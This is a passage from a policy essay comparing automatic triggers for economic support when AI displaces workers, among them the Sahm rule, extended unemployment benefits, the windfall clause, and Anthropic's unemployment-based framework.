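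The substitutability of tasks may also change. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect AI to begin as a tool that makes human work more valuable and perhaps end as a replacement for it. In the final stage, nearly all income would go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. The value of 0.66 comes from an economy in the first stage, so a government that kept using it later would be relying on the formula in conditions where it no longer applied.

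Growiec and colleagues argue that only policies that spread the ownership of AI capital, or the income from it, would reduce inequality for long. Their argument is theoretical rather than empirical, but it supports Nayebi's emphasis on public claims to AI income.

### The Sahm rule

No payments start when AI reaches Nayebi's threshold. The United States has more experience with economic triggers meant to start payments. The best known is the Sahm rule for detecting recessions.

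*Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, by Claudia Sahm, proposes automatic payments to every adult, with half as much for each dependent child, when rising unemployment indicates that a recession has probably begun. The payments would start when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest such average in the previous 12 months. They would total 0.7 per cent of GDP in the first year and continue for longer in a severe recession.

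Sahm chose a change in unemployment rather than a fixed level because the normal level shifts over time. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England had this problem with their fixed unemployment thresholds.

The rule has a good record. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) found that it had detected all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. In two cases it also gave a signal before the recession started, and in November 1976 it gave one that no recession followed. Sahm's own count, which starts in 1970 and uses the figures available at the time, has no false alarms.

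In the 2008 recession, the rule's main advantage would have been to keep support going for longer. Congress passed a law for one-off payments in February 2008, two months before the rule would have given its signal, but it withdrew support too soon. Its last broad tax cut for households expired at the end of 2012, when unemployment was still 2.7 percentage points above its pre-recession level. The payments Sahm proposed would probably have continued, because they stop only when unemployment is within 2 points of its level at the first payment.

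Automatic payments also need preparation. In 2008 the tax authority expected to need 60 days to program its computers after Congress settled the details. Sahm proposes that the government do this work, and find people who don't file tax returns, before a recession starts.

### The signal in 2024

In July 2024 the measure reached 0.53 points. Sahm said the same day that she didn't think a recession was under way (Daniel, *This recession indicator is flashing red*, 2024). Output was growing, and the Congressional Research Service calculated that about a third of the increase in unemployment came from people who had started or resumed looking for work. By April 2026 the committee that dates American recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025 (DatasetIQ, *The Sahm Rule Explained*, 2026).

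If Sahm's proposal had been law, the government would have sent out roughly $200 billion while the economy was growing. The country would have lost less than it paid out, since the money would have gone to households, but the payments would have added to public debt and perhaps to inflation. Sahm also suggested a version that would have limited the damage. Congress would agree on the size and recipients of the payments beforehand, and the signal would only prompt a vote on whether to send them.

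Another way to avoid this false alarm is to add a fixed unemployment rate to the rule. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Automatic Stabilizers*, modelled household payments that start after unemployment rises rapidly by 0.5 percentage points and stop when it falls below 5 per cent. In July 2024 unemployment was 4.3 per cent, already below that stopping point.

The rule misses slow rises in unemployment, a flaw that matters more for AI than for ordinary recessions. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 percentage points a year, it would go from 4 to 8 per cent in a decade without triggering the rule. A government worried about gradual job losses therefore needs a trigger based on the level of unemployment as well as one based on its rate of change.

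### Unemployment benefits that extend themselves

American law already contains such triggers. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, and since 1970 the Extended Benefits programme has added 13 or 20 weeks in states where unemployment is high.

Every state must use a trigger based on the insured unemployment rate, which counts people claiming regular benefits. The extra weeks begin when this rate averages at least 5 per cent over 13 weeks and is at least 20 per cent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. States may also adopt a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, starting at 6.5 per cent. NELP (2009), an American workers' rights group, argued during the 2007–09 recession that the triggers were so strict that states rarely qualified.

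In 2020 the programme switched on in all but one state, then ended early in 33 states even though long-term unemployment was high, as *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* explains. The insured rate leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits, so it can fall because people have been out of work too long to be counted. In Arkansas the extra weeks ended on 17 October. The US Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020), issued that December, put the state's insured rate at 2.6 per cent and its total unemployment rate at 7.0 per cent.

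The insured rate would also miss some of the people AI is most likely to affect early. Graduates who can't find a first job usually don't qualify for unemployment benefits, so the rate doesn't count them. Comparing the rate with the previous two years would make a lasting loss of jobs look normal once unemployment had been high for that long.

Automatic triggers aren't always better than decisions made at the time. *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, 2022) uses simulated job histories to compare common proposals for triggers with what Congress did in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09. Congress added about as many weeks of benefits as the triggers would have, but concentrated them more in the weakest job markets. The triggers would have cost almost nothing extra, so the argument for them is that workers could rely on the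 help even if Congress was slow or divided.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that Nayebi cites, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large compared with the world economy.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company has promised to give away 20 per cent of any profit above 1 per cent of that output. If it made a profit of $2 trillion, $0.8 trillion would be above the threshold, and the company would give away $160 billion. That would be one of the largest donations in history, but it would cover only about a twentieth of Nayebi's transfer for the United States alone.

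A promise to share AI profits above a threshold costs a company little when it is made, because profits that large seem unlikely. It also needs less lead time than a safety threshold, because the profits themselves provide the money to be shared.

Profit is a weak indicator of how much AI has changed the economy, though. If AI companies compete fiercely, most of the gains could go to their customers or chip suppliers, and millions of people could lose their jobs without any company reaching the threshold. A company could also keep its reported profit down by spending more on data centres or moving income to another firm. A voluntary promise has the same weakness as a company safety policy, because the company will most want to change it when the payment falls due. A binding contract would help, but somebody would need the right to enforce it.

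### Triggers proposed for AI

In its June economic framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a set of triggers for the American government. The framework uses the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger" because people understand the rate and the government measures it regularly.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all, wage insurance, training, tax credits for firms that retain workers |
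| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for people who have used them up, rules to manage the pace of job losses |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, with new taxes and ways to share AI income |

Anthropic would also make extended benefits automatic and uniform across the states. It wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, the share of people in the labour force and labour's share of national income, because people can keep their jobs while pay and security get worse. It sets no numerical thresholds for these measures, so governments can use them to inform a decision but not to trigger one.

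The framework's highest level is also vague, because it could refer to the unemployment peak of almost 15 per cent in April 2020 or the peak of about 25 per cent in the 1930s.

The unemployment rate also doesn't show why people lost their jobs. It reached 10 per cent in 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. The cause hardly matters for longer unemployment benefits, since people who lose their jobs need money whatever the reason. But rules that slow the adoption of AI would do little good in a recession caused by a banking crisis.

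Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2024), in *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, suggest using the amount of AI capital relative to labour as a marker closer to the cause. In their model, based on Australian data, the ratio of capital to labour normally grows by 1.8 per cent a year. If AI raised that to 7 per cent, about twice as many people would be unemployed or underemployed by 2050 as otherwise. Beyond some rate of growth in the ratio, even rapid job creation can't prevent a fall in spending. But that rate would be hard to write into law, because it depends on how fast new jobs appear and the model's main relationships are assumptions about an economy nobody has seen.

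None of the unemployment triggers is close to being met. Unemployment was 4.3 per cent when Anthropic published its framework, according to Fortune (2026), and 4 per cent in November. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that new benefit claims had fallen to their lowest level since 1969, although the Thanksgiving holiday reduced the count. The Sahm rule was also below its trigger in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026).

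Anthropic wants to open the investment accounts before the first trigger is reached because they need years to grow. At an annual return of 5 per cent, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 in five years and $2,650 in 20. The framework therefore places the accounts at the lowest level and requires them to start before any disruption is visible.

Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share of taxes, but it reserves new taxes for the highest level of unemployment and isn't yet ready to recommend any. Nayebi would start much earlier, because claims on AI income become harder to establish once contracts, ownership and tax arrangements have settled. Nayebi has the better argument, because new taxes take years to design and pass, and AI companies will have more money to fight them later. Congress could pass a tax now that takes effect only when AI income reaches a stated share of GDP, but it would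 first have to require companies to report that income.
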